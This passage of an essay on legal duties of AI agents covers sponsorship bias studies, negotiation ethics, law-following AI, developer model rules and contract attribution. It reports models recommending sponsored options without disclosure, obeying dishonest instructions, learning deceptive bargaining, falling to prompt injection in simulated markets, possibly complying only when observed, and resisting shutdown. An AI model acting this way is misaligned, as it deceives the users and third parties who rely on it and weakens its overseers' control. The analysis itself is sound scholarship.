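*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, which contains a deployer's standing instructions, encouraged each model to favour airlines that had a commission deal with the booking site. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

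In another experiment, the user had already picked a non-sponsored airline. Every model still sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Although the assistants were disloyal to the user, Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

The models were partly following the company that had deployed them, but their training must matter as well, because the prompt was worded as a suggestion and different models responded to it very differently. The deployer could not always fix the problem by changing the instructions. When Wu and colleagues told the models to consider only the customer's interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

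*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models. The ten that were new to the test chose the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. If Ana's agent works similarly, its choice depends little on whether hotel A pays 12% or 2%, and more on being told to favour hotel A and on Ana sounding as if she can afford it.

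Users can protect themselves to some extent. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the sponsored rate on those ten models fell to 1.0%. However, the same request told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, so the result shows whether the assistant follows instructions rather than whether it is loyal to the user without them. Such a request works for people who know to make it and who care mainly about price. It wouldn't help the person in financial distress to whom GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials.

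*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments that tested how well 2,012 frequent e-book readers resisted persuasion. Each participant chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among participants who used an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one. Among those who used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a significant difference. Among those whose chatbot was told to persuade them, 61.2% chose a sponsored book.

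The researchers then warned another group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". In this group 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly lower. This suggests that disclosure alone does little. Unlike Ana, though, participants could ignore the label without harm, because the books were free and the sponsored ones were no worse on average. A label might work better next to a visible price difference of 50 euros, but most of the effect would then come from the price.

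Models can favour their own makers even without sponsorship. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products for various tasks. The models placed their own maker's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified, equivalent to one place in every fifth ranking. This effect is small compared with the sponsorship results. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a much larger effect in word-association tasks, where models paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's, its preference switched to the competitor. Deployers might therefore be able to reduce the bias by changing what they tell the model about itself.

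None of this shows that the large chatbots favour sponsors in their answers today. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the companies' own documentation and found that they usually kept advertisements labelled and separate from the answer. ChatGPT, for instance, could show ads below its responses to some users. The experiments more closely resemble a travel app that earns commission, like the one Ana is using.

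### Do the usual remedies still work?

Principals have traditionally used incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control their agents. Kolt argues that all three work less well when the agent is software.

Incentives give the agent a reason to want what the principal wants, as when a company pays its managers partly in shares. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots don't necessarily care about money and "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Making an AI agent care about its own money would only create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which incentives can't provide.

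The finding that commission rates barely matter supports Kolt about the software. But the developer does care about money, so Ana could offer it a share of whatever it saves her below 600 euros. Hotel B saves her 60 euros and hotel A saves her 10, so the right choice saves her 50 euros more. To outbid a commission of 70.80 euros, she would have to promise the developer more than 140% of her savings. Incentives fail here because the hotel is offering more than Ana stands to lose, which is an old problem that has nothing to do with AI. In such cases it makes more sense to prohibit the commission or to make the developer hand it over.

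Kolt points out that AI agents may act too fast and at too large a scale for people to monitor, and that it is odd to ask people to check systems built to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways. This seems right about Ana watching her own bookings. It is less convincing about monitoring in general, because software can be tested in a way that human agents can't. Wu and colleagues gave a model the same request a hundred times while changing the sponsors at random, which a human travel agent would notice.

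Such audits are easy to get wrong, though. A technical setting in Maier and colleagues' first attempt made the sponsored rate look like 4.7% when it should have been around 65%. The results also go out of date. GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight 45% of the time in their test, while the earlier figures implied about 71%, and they suspect OpenAI changed the model in between. An outside auditor would also need to know what the deployer's system prompt says.

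Enforcement means ending the relationship, imposing penalties or damaging the agent's reputation. Kolt worries that some AI agents will be too costly to switch off or will resist shutdown, and that fines and disgrace won't deter software. The first worry applies more to a system that runs a company's warehouse than to Ana's app, which she can delete in seconds if she learns what it did. The second is correct, and it is a serious problem for fiduciary law, which relies on the threat of liability to make close supervision unnecessary. But companies do respond to fines and bad press, so Kolt's argument does not weaken the case for deterring the software's makers.

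### Who could owe the duty

The software is the least plausible candidate, for the same reasons that it can't be a legal agent. "Loyalty" may also not describe anything in a program. Reviewing Kolt's article for Jotwell in 2025, the legal scholar Eliza Mik asked whether one should speak of conflicts of interest or of "ill-defined objective functions, sloppy prompts, or simply bad programming". Such faults could explain why an agent misreads a price, but they don't fit hotel A, where the program may be working exactly as a company intended and the company has a real conflict of interest.

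The deployer is the most natural candidate for the duty, because the travel company deals with Ana directly and can agree to act for her. But the commission in her case goes to the developer, and the travel company may not know about it. A duty that binds only the deployer would give companies a reason to direct such payments to the developer instead. The developer can shape the model's preferences through training, but it may have no contract with Ana, and it serves millions of people at once.

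A sensible rule would therefore put the duty on any company that can influence the choice and profits from it. The duty would have to be narrower than a private lawyer's, because the company can't do its best for two users of the app who both want the last room at hotel B. It can still refrain from sending either of them to hotel A for its own profit.

Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) argues that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because people give them sensitive information, depend on them, and cannot inspect what they do. Balkin concludes that such companies should owe their users legal duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor owes, since they may still earn money from advertising.

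Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in reply, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), that directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. These will conflict with any duty to users when the company, unlike a doctor, makes its money by selling access to them. They also feared that the label would flatter the big platforms and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as competition law. Balkin's defenders can answer the point about directors, because a duty to shareholders has never entitled a company to break other laws for profit. The point about business models is harder to answer, because if a business depends on steering its users, a duty of loyalty to them must either be very weak or amount to a ban on the business.

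AI agents somewhat strengthen Balkin's case. Khan and Pozen had social networks and search engines in mind, which people don't ask to spend money for them, whereas Ana has delegated a decision about spending 600 euros. Fiduciary duties were made for this kind of delegation. A company that charges her a subscription could also be loyal to her without giving up its main income.

### What people expect of an AI in a human role

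Balkin's comparison with doctors depends partly on what people expect from those they rely on, which differs between relationships. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies that asked Americans how far various relationships should involve care, hierarchy, fair exchange and sex or romance. People expected a lot of care and little exchange between siblings, and more hierarchy and exchange between boss and employee. These expectations were better than measures of kinship or closeness at predicting how wrong other participants would find a given act, such as refusing a reasonable order.

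Reinecke and colleagues propose running the same studies with an AI in the human's place. One group would rate how much care or deference an AI assistant, teacher or companion should show. Another would judge stories in which the AI meets or violates that standard, for instance a companion that makes fun of someone's sadness. There is reason to expect different answers than for humans, because an AI has no needs for the user to care about in return, assuming, as the researchers do, that it isn't sentient, and because a company is involved in every exchange. The paper reports no results for AI.

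Research on what people expect from booking agents would bear on Ana's case. If people expect an agent to behave like a personal assistant, an undisclosed commission abuses their trust. If they expect something more like a shop, a clearly labelled commission is easier to defend. But expectations can't settle what companies owe their users, because companies influence those expectations. If every booking agent took commissions for ten years, people would come to expect it but would still be paying 50 euros too much.

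### Proposals for loyal agents

Most proposals start from the principle that an AI agent should put its user's interests ahead of everyone else's, and then try to make this specific enough to enforce. Kolt describes a duty to tell users about facts that might create a conflict of interest, and a duty not to reveal information against their interests. The second duty would forbid Ana's agent from telling hotels that she is willing to pay 600 euros.

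Some designs allow advertising but try to keep it visible. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes a model that fetches sponsored material through a separate channel and marks it internally, so that it can distinguish sponsored text when writing an answer. The design also allows for disclaimers and lets users opt out. However, it treats users' acceptance of an ad as a possible reward signal for training, which could teach the model to persuade. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that a label would do little to counteract this persuasion.

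Kolt also proposes a presumption of disloyalty that the company has to rebut, an idea adapted from the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. This seems the most useful of the proposals for someone in Ana's position, because it deals with hidden action. She would only need to show that hotel A paid a commission. The companies would then have to show why hotel A was the better choice for her, and they couldn't, because an equally good hotel was available for 540 euros. They would also have a reason to record which hotels the agent considered and why it rejected the others, since without that record they would lose even when the agent had chosen well.

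## What an agent owes people it does not work for

An AI agent can be loyal to Ana and still treat everyone else badly. To get her a cheaper room, it could falsely tell a hotel that a competitor has offered 450 euros, or threaten the manager with fake reviews. Neither would breach a duty to Ana. A human agent has separate duties to the people on the other side, and working for someone doesn't suspend those duties. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent who acts unlawfully on a principal's orders is still personally liable.

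Four of these duties matter most for AI agents:

- No deceit. The agent must not lead people to act on something false, whether through a lie or through true statements arranged to mislead.
- No manipulation, which is harder to define. Roughly, it means influencing people by getting around their judgment instead of giving them something to weigh. Forty messages in one night, sent until a tired clerk gives in, may not contain a single lie.
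- No lawbreaking, even when the user asks for it.
- Ordinary care, which means avoiding risks to others that a reasonable person would avoid.

None of these requires the agent to be generous. It doesn't have to make sure that the hotel gets a good price.

An agent's duties to bystanders are the easiest to overlook because bystanders aren't there to complain. Desai and Riedl imagine a user telling an agent to write 100,000 posts that falsely call a politician a paid foreign operative and appear to come from many different people. Making the agent more obedient and loyal to the user would only make it better at this.

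How much care an agent owes strangers is less clear. If Ana's agent holds four hotel rooms for a day and a family finds the hotel full, the family probably has no legal claim, since negligence law seldom compensates strangers for losses other than injury or property damage. The agent should still release the other three rooms as soon as it has chosen one, because Ana loses nothing by it.

### Hard bargaining and deception

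Suppose Ana's agent writes to the owner of a small guesthouse who is asking 590 euros. Ana would pay up to 600. The agent can open at 480, refuse to reveal her limit, point out that November is a quiet month, and walk away if the owner won't lower the price. The owner may find this annoying, but the agent hasn't led them to believe anything false.

The agent may not invent a rival offer of 450 euros. If the owner believes the lie and accepts 460, the owner loses up to 130 euros, because Ana would have paid the full price.

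The claim "480 is the most she can pay" is harder to classify. It is false, but people often say such things when they bargain. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under the official commentary, claims about what a party would settle for ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact, because negotiators don't take them literally.

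That excuse depends on a convention that both sides know, and the guesthouse owner may assume that the software is just reporting a number from Ana's settings. Until people discount such claims from AI agents as they do from each other, a safer rule is to let an agent keep the limit secret but not state a false one. Keeping it secret protects Ana's budget nearly as well as lying about it.

Legal definitions of fraud usually require knowledge or intent, and attributing either to software is controversial. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law has several workable ways around this. One is to ask whether we could infer intent if a person had acted the same way. If the agent claimed to have an offer of 450 euros but its log shows none, a human negotiator who made that claim with the same records would have been lying.

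### Who gains when agents bargain

Software can learn deceptive tactics that nobody asked for. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained bargaining programs on human negotiations and then rewarded them for good deals. Some learned to feign interest in an item worthless to them so they could later "concede" it in exchange for something of value.

An agent can also gain by deceiving the other party in a negotiation. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) found in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* that a language model improved its payoff by 20% against a standard GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers prompted the deception, so the result doesn't show how often agents deceive on their own.

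A large experiment suggests that agents can negotiate well without tricking the other side. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, then held over 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, did better on every main measure. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, meaning text that the other side's model mistakes for an instruction. Because participants chose their agents' styles, the results don't prove that warmth caused the success, but they weaken the excuse that an agent has to treat the other side unfairly to serve its user.

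Users with weaker agents lose money even if nobody cheats. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had models trade consumer goods with each other. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the test, earned the least as a seller and spent the most as a buyer. Some agents also overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals. A stronger agent probably has no duty to hold back against a weaker one, just as a good lawyer is allowed to beat a bad one. Exploiting an obvious malfunction is different, because the other user has in effect lost control of the bargaining.

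Manipulation can cost users far more than poor bargaining does. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some sellers tried to manipulate buyers' agents. Under strong prompt injection, GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the malicious sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. A seller could exploit this by answering first, which is hard to call wrongful. I think the developer of the buyer's agent should be responsible for fixing this tendency.

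In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 3,552 people played two-player games for money. Players were less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the other person. Ana might therefore get a worse deal from the guesthouse owner just because she used an AI agent, even if it writes politely.

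### Cheating through a machine

Some users, unlike the innocent ones discussed so far, want their agents to behave badly, and delegation makes it easier to want this without admitting it. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a 2021 article in which Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan observe that people seldom tell a delegate to break the rules, and instead name the outcome they want and "turn a blind eye" to how the delegate achieves it.

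Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Most of the studies used a standard test of honesty, in which participants see a die roll, report the result, and earn more money for reporting a higher number. Some participants reported the number themselves, while others decided how a machine should report it for them.

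The way they gave instructions made an enormous difference:

| How participants reported the roll | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | about 75% |
| Chose the examples the machine learned from | about half |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

People have to spell out the lie when they write a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", but not when they turn a dial toward "profit". The pattern held whether participants chose to delegate or were required to.

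The researchers then let people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model to carry out. People didn't consistently ask models to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the models were much more likely to comply. Human agents followed fully dishonest instructions less than half the time, while the models followed them in most cases. Warnings against cheating reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning was blunt, named the specific task, and appeared alongside the user's own request.

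The sums were small, and the only victims were researchers who had designed the game to allow cheating. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not apply to current ones. The finding about goals depends less on the model, because it concerns what people ask for. It is also more worrying for AI agents, whose main attraction is that users can state a goal and leave the rest to the software. A user who says "Get me a room for under 500, I don't care how" is giving much the same kind of instruction as someone setting the dial.

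### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its user. Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, a henchman obeys the law when the harm from getting caught would outweigh the benefit of the offence. They propose building law-following AI instead, meaning agents that are loyal within the law and refuse seriously illegal acts even when their users insist.

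Their argument starts from the premise that agents will be able to do anything a person can do at a computer, including commit fraud, extortion and money laundering. In one of their scenarios, a criminal group's agent finds a 16-year-old who has just made a large profit on cryptocurrency, threatens to send fabricated images of him to everyone he knows, and collects $90,000.

They add that loyalty doesn't make an agent lawful, and that some customers will prefer a henchman because every legal constraint is "a tax on the principal's goals". The die-roll studies support the claim about customers, at least for minor dishonesty.

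The next premise is that punishment after the fact is sometimes too weak. A henchman has no selfish reason to testify against its user for a lighter sentence, and it can hide its methods even from the user, who can then honestly deny knowing about them. Also, governments and officials often have legal immunity.

Today's models can read laws written in ordinary language and reason about them, so developers no longer have to translate each statute into code. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require people to design them to comply, at least where agents exercise government power. They are unsure how much further the requirement should extend.

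Agency law offers the best precedent. It requires human agents to obey only lawful instructions. It didn't have to make them able to refuse unlawful ones, because people can always refuse, but software refuses only if someone builds it to. Companies and governments, which are also artificial actors, have built-in safeguards against unlawful conduct. States charter corporations only for lawful purposes, directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their duty to it, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders.

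An obvious objection is that nobody has decided which laws the agent should follow. Ana's booking could involve Portuguese consumer law and the laws of the places where she lives and where the developer is based. O'Keefe and colleagues would begin with central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs). In a discussion of O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1*, a critic replied that an AI that follows human preferences will obey obviously good laws anyway. This seems wrong when the AI follows the preferences of a user who is an extortionist, even if most people condemn extortion.

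The agent would also have to interpret the law, at least initially. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could consult lawyers in hard cases and might sometimes take a legal risk. Human agents do much the same, and courts correct them later. But a human travel agent who misreads a rule harms only a few customers, while a widely used model will repeat its mistake for millions of people. The developer's interpretation could in effect become the law until a court rejects it. It would therefore make sense for agents to refuse only when an act is clearly illegal, and to explain the risk to the user when its legality is arguable.

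A more serious objection is that some laws are unjust. A law-following agent might refuse to help someone hide from persecution if hiding is a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that laws passed by a democratic legislature have more legitimacy than values chosen by a company. Their agents would also follow constitutional law, which restrains rulers as well as citizens. In another of their scenarios, a president orders a military team of AI agents to assassinate a political rival, and law-following agents would refuse. This is a good answer for a constitutional democracy, but it offers little protection against a government that can rewrite the law before giving the order. The proposal at least asks agents only to refuse illegal acts, so an agent that refused to help a persecuted person would not be required to report them.

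Users would lose some control, including over offences so minor that hardly anyone enforces the law against them. But Ana never had a right to make a human agent break the law for her, and she can still break it herself. She would lose the distance from the act, which made cheating easier in Köbis's experiments.

Developers may not be able to build such agents reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal foundations and technical constraints. An agent might obey the law when tested and stop when nobody is watching. This possibility makes it difficult for governments to verify that agents will refuse illegal orders before giving those agents power, as *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes.

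### The rules developers have written

No general law yet requires AI agents to behave this way, so outsiders depend heavily on the rules developers write for their own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude's "principals" are those whose instructions it should follow, namely Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users. Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

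In the guesthouse case, this permits the opening offer of 480 euros and rules out the invented rival. It probably rules out the false limit too, because Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid even white lies. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, a forum post, quotes a further rule that Claude should be courteous to other AI agents if they are courteous, but doesn't have to follow their instructions. That rule also protects Ana, since a hotel's agent might otherwise persuade her agent to accept a higher price.

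OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attention to the circumstances of "those affected", which can cover a hotel owner or a family looking for a room. But OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command that includes only itself, developers and users. Other people's interests can give the model reason to act carefully, but their instructions have no authority over it.

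This matters because users can switch off some of the protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the "root" level, which only OpenAI can change, to the "user" level, where a user can explicitly override it. Ana could perhaps tell her agent to hold as many rooms as it likes and not worry about other guests. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports a Claude model's view that users could already do much the same. Ana still cannot override some other rules. The root level still covers violations of applicable laws, and under a new note the model must not get around prohibitions by delegating the forbidden act to another agent.

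Microsoft published a 37-page draft code in September 2026 to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code covers the company's in-house models and puts human control first. *THE Journal* reported that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. That would help outsiders whenever the rules protect them. If the rules required honesty, for example, an agent that couldn't get Ana's price honestly would have to come back without it. But a model that always accepts human control will also accept control by a human who is inconsiderate of others, unless another rule stops it.

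| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Revised October 2026 | Draft, for use from 2027 |
| Main emphasis | Character and judgment | Five values and a chain of command | Human control |
| Protection for outsiders | No harming or deceiving third parties for a principal | Care for those affected, and legal limits | Failing a task before breaking a rule |

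All three companies wrote their own rules. The constitution lists Anthropic employees, "several Claude models" and many others as contributors, and acknowledges external reviewers. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft has asked the public for comments on its draft, so a hotel owner could in principle send some in. But commenting on a draft is much weaker than having a right under the final version.

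Outsiders have essentially no standing under the published rules. The guesthouse owner has no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI, and neither company has promised the owner anything that a court would obviously enforce. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, but this binds Anthropic's training and instructions, and Anthropic can revise the document. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, would like Anthropic to commit to always consulting the constitution's lead author and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to announcing publicly if it overrides either. That proposal would still give guesthouse owners no say in how the model treats them.

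## When an agent's agreement binds

A guesthouse owner can enforce a contract, but not the rules that AI companies write for their models. It isn't always obvious whether a contract exists. A contract needs agreement, which usually means one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. Suppose the Lisbon hotel also answers through an AI agent, and at three in the morning the two agents settle on 540 euros with breakfast and free cancellation until Tuesday. Ana and the hotel's manager are both asleep, and neither has heard of the other.

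The problem is older than today's agents. Kolt cites a 1996 article by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison called "Can Computers Make Contracts?" Part of the answer is that courts have never required people to know what they agreed to. They mostly look at what each side's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, so signing a form unread still binds the signer. But someone has to have signed, so the law needs a way to decide whose acceptance the agent sent, and what happens when no person would have sent it.

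### Three ways to find an agreement

One approach treats the agent as a communication tool, like a telephone. Its messages count as Ana's, so she has accepted whatever it accepts. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake, even though the driver had already had an accident. The court blamed the people who had programmed and supervised the computer. This approach is simple and gives the hotel certainty, but it is hard on Ana. The comparison is also strained, because a telephone carries words that the caller chose.

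Chopra and White propose a second approach, which treats the software like a human agent even though it can neither consent nor pay. Its agreements bind Ana only if they fall within its actual or apparent authority.

The third approach is a special rule of attribution. Under a statute, an automated system's output counts as the act of a particular person, and a separate rule sets out when that person can escape the consequences. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws for countries to enact, takes this approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Its guide to the law calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality", which resembles the first approach, but the escape rule depends on what the other side should have known, much as apparent authority does. This combination seems the most promising for AI agents because a court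 can apply it without deciding what kind of thing the agent is.

### The American rules

Nearly every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. UNCITRAL lists it among the laws influenced by its earlier model law on electronic commerce. Section 14 provides that the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. It also covers a person dealing with a machine, as when Ana clicks a button she knows will complete a booking. Under section 14, the hotel couldn't escape the 540-euro booking just because its manager was asleep.

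Suppose Ana books on the hotel's website herself and types 11 rooms instead of 1. Under Section 10, she can undo the booking if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the hotel promptly once she learns of the error, follow its reasonable instructions for returning anything she received, and not have benefited from it.

This rule protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine. If Ana's agent orders the 11 rooms, no individual has made the error, so under section 10 the ordinary law of mistake applies.

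Another part of section 10 may suit AI agents better. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it. Suppose the hotel and Ana's app had agreed to check every booking against her signed spending limit. If the hotel skipped the check and accepted 640 euros, Ana would have a good argument for getting out of the booking.

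### The UNCITRAL model law

UNCITRAL adopted its model law in July 2024. It covers both deterministic systems, which always produce the same output from the same input, and non-deterministic ones. Under Article 5, which resembles section 14 of the American Act, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed what the system did.

Article 7 determines whose act it was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The UNCITRAL guide lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the Lisbon booking these factors conflict. The travel company deploys the agent and controls most of its settings, but Ana gets the room and everyone understands that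 the booking is for her, so she is probably the user. Attribution doesn't settle liability, and Ana keeps any claim she has against the travel company.

Article 8 is the escape rule, and countries may leave it out. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

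If Ana's agent agrees to pay 64,000 euros for an ordinary room, both conditions are met. If it agrees to pay 640 euros, the second condition probably fails, because the hotel sees a normal price and doesn't know about her limit.

The first condition could also cause problems as people become familiar with agents. In her review for Jotwell, Eliza Mik asks whether people who hand payment details to an inherently unpredictable system deserve protection at all. A hotel could similarly argue that anyone who uses an AI agent should expect odd bookings. But the guide applies this condition to the particular action in its circumstances, and someone who knows that software sometimes fails does not necessarily expect it to pay 64,000 euros.

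A bigger weakness is that Article 8 applies "unless otherwise agreed". A hotel could say in its booking terms that every automated booking is final, and Ana's agent would accept that clause with the rest. Ana would then have to rely on the controls on unfair terms in consumer protection law, which the model law leaves in place.

No country seems to have enacted the model law yet. The overview of enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September has no column for it, and the newest model law listed dates from 2022. By contrast, UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce has shaped legislation in 88 states. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade may speed adoption, though it too has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. It covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* says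 it aims to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts.

### Quoine v. B2C2

The leading case on mistakes in contracts made by machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the routine buy and sell orders on it. B2C2 traded there with software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen.

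On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped producing new orders. Over six days, orders on the exchange dwindled. The exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers trading with borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, as possibly unable to repay their loans. It began automatically buying ether for them at the best price available.

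Boonen had anticipated that his software might find too few orders to calculate a price. To keep it running, he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04. Because almost nobody else was selling, the exchange matched the customers' purchases with B2C2's offers in 13 trades, at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin.

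Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, citing a term that made filled orders irreversible. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the warning had never become part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it, or should have.

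The majority rejected this argument for two reasons. First, the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly, but they were not mistaken about the terms of the trades, since both sides' programs had worked as designed. Second, even if that counted as the right kind of mistake, B2C2 didn't know about it. Software has no knowledge, and nobody at B2C2 was watching, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew. It asked whether Boonen wrote the program knowing, or with reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept 10 bitcoin, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The relevant period ran from the programming to the moment of contract, so the test would also have covered a person who discovered the problem and let the software keep trading.

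Boonen passed this test. He had wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual market conditions, and he had thought such trades were unlikely. The trial judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". Mance thought the court should ask what any reasonable trader would have concluded on learning what had happened. The evidence on this was embarrassing for B2C2, because early the next morning Boonen had e-mailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". In Mance's view, the majority's test required Boonen to foresee the future and bound people to results that everyone recognised at once as errors.

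The majority replied that the traders had chosen a system in which nobody got a last look before a deal closed, and that a court should not add one afterwards. This argument works well for professional traders, who can negotiate rules for cancelling bad trades. It is less convincing for Ana, who can't negotiate the hotel's terms and may not realise that she has given up a last look.

### When nobody programmed the answer

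The majority's test was workable because Boonen had picked the number 10, which made his state of mind relevant. The majority stressed that his software was deterministic, but a language model can also be run so that it always gives the same answer to the same input, without anyone having chosen that answer.

It is unclear who would take Boonen's place in Ana's case. The developer trained the model, the travel company wrote its standing instructions, and Ana set the goal. None of them had considered what the hotel would charge for that night in November.

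The test can still catch deliberate exploitation. The travel company has guilty knowledge if it instructs its agent to find pricing errors and book before hotels notice, and so does Ana if the app shows her an absurd price and she approves it. The court also treated wilful blindness as knowledge, so Ana couldn't protect herself by switching off alerts to avoid learning about errors. But many mispriced bookings will be made without anyone knowing about the error, and under the majority's test they would all stand.

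Suppose the agent's log reads "price appears to be an error, book quickly". No person knew this, but it would be strange to treat Ana's side as ignorant. In the law of agency, what a human agent knows about a transaction generally counts as the principal's knowledge, and courts could treat the log in the same way. Their decisions would then depend on the quality of logs, which companies control and which may not show why a model acted. The UNCITRAL guide explains that the drafters considered a rule on state of mind based on a system's design and the circumstances of its deployment, but left the matter to judges.

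Mance's test avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on who programmed the agent or what anyone was thinking beforehand. Its drawback is uncertainty, which grows when software passes goods on quickly. B2C2's program had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance would have let a court refuse to undo a deal if undoing it would hurt innocent third parties. His test seems better for learned systems, at least when the error is glaring.

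### The six-euro room

Suppose the Lisbon hotel means to charge 600 euros for a room, but an employee types 6. Ana's agent books it within seconds.

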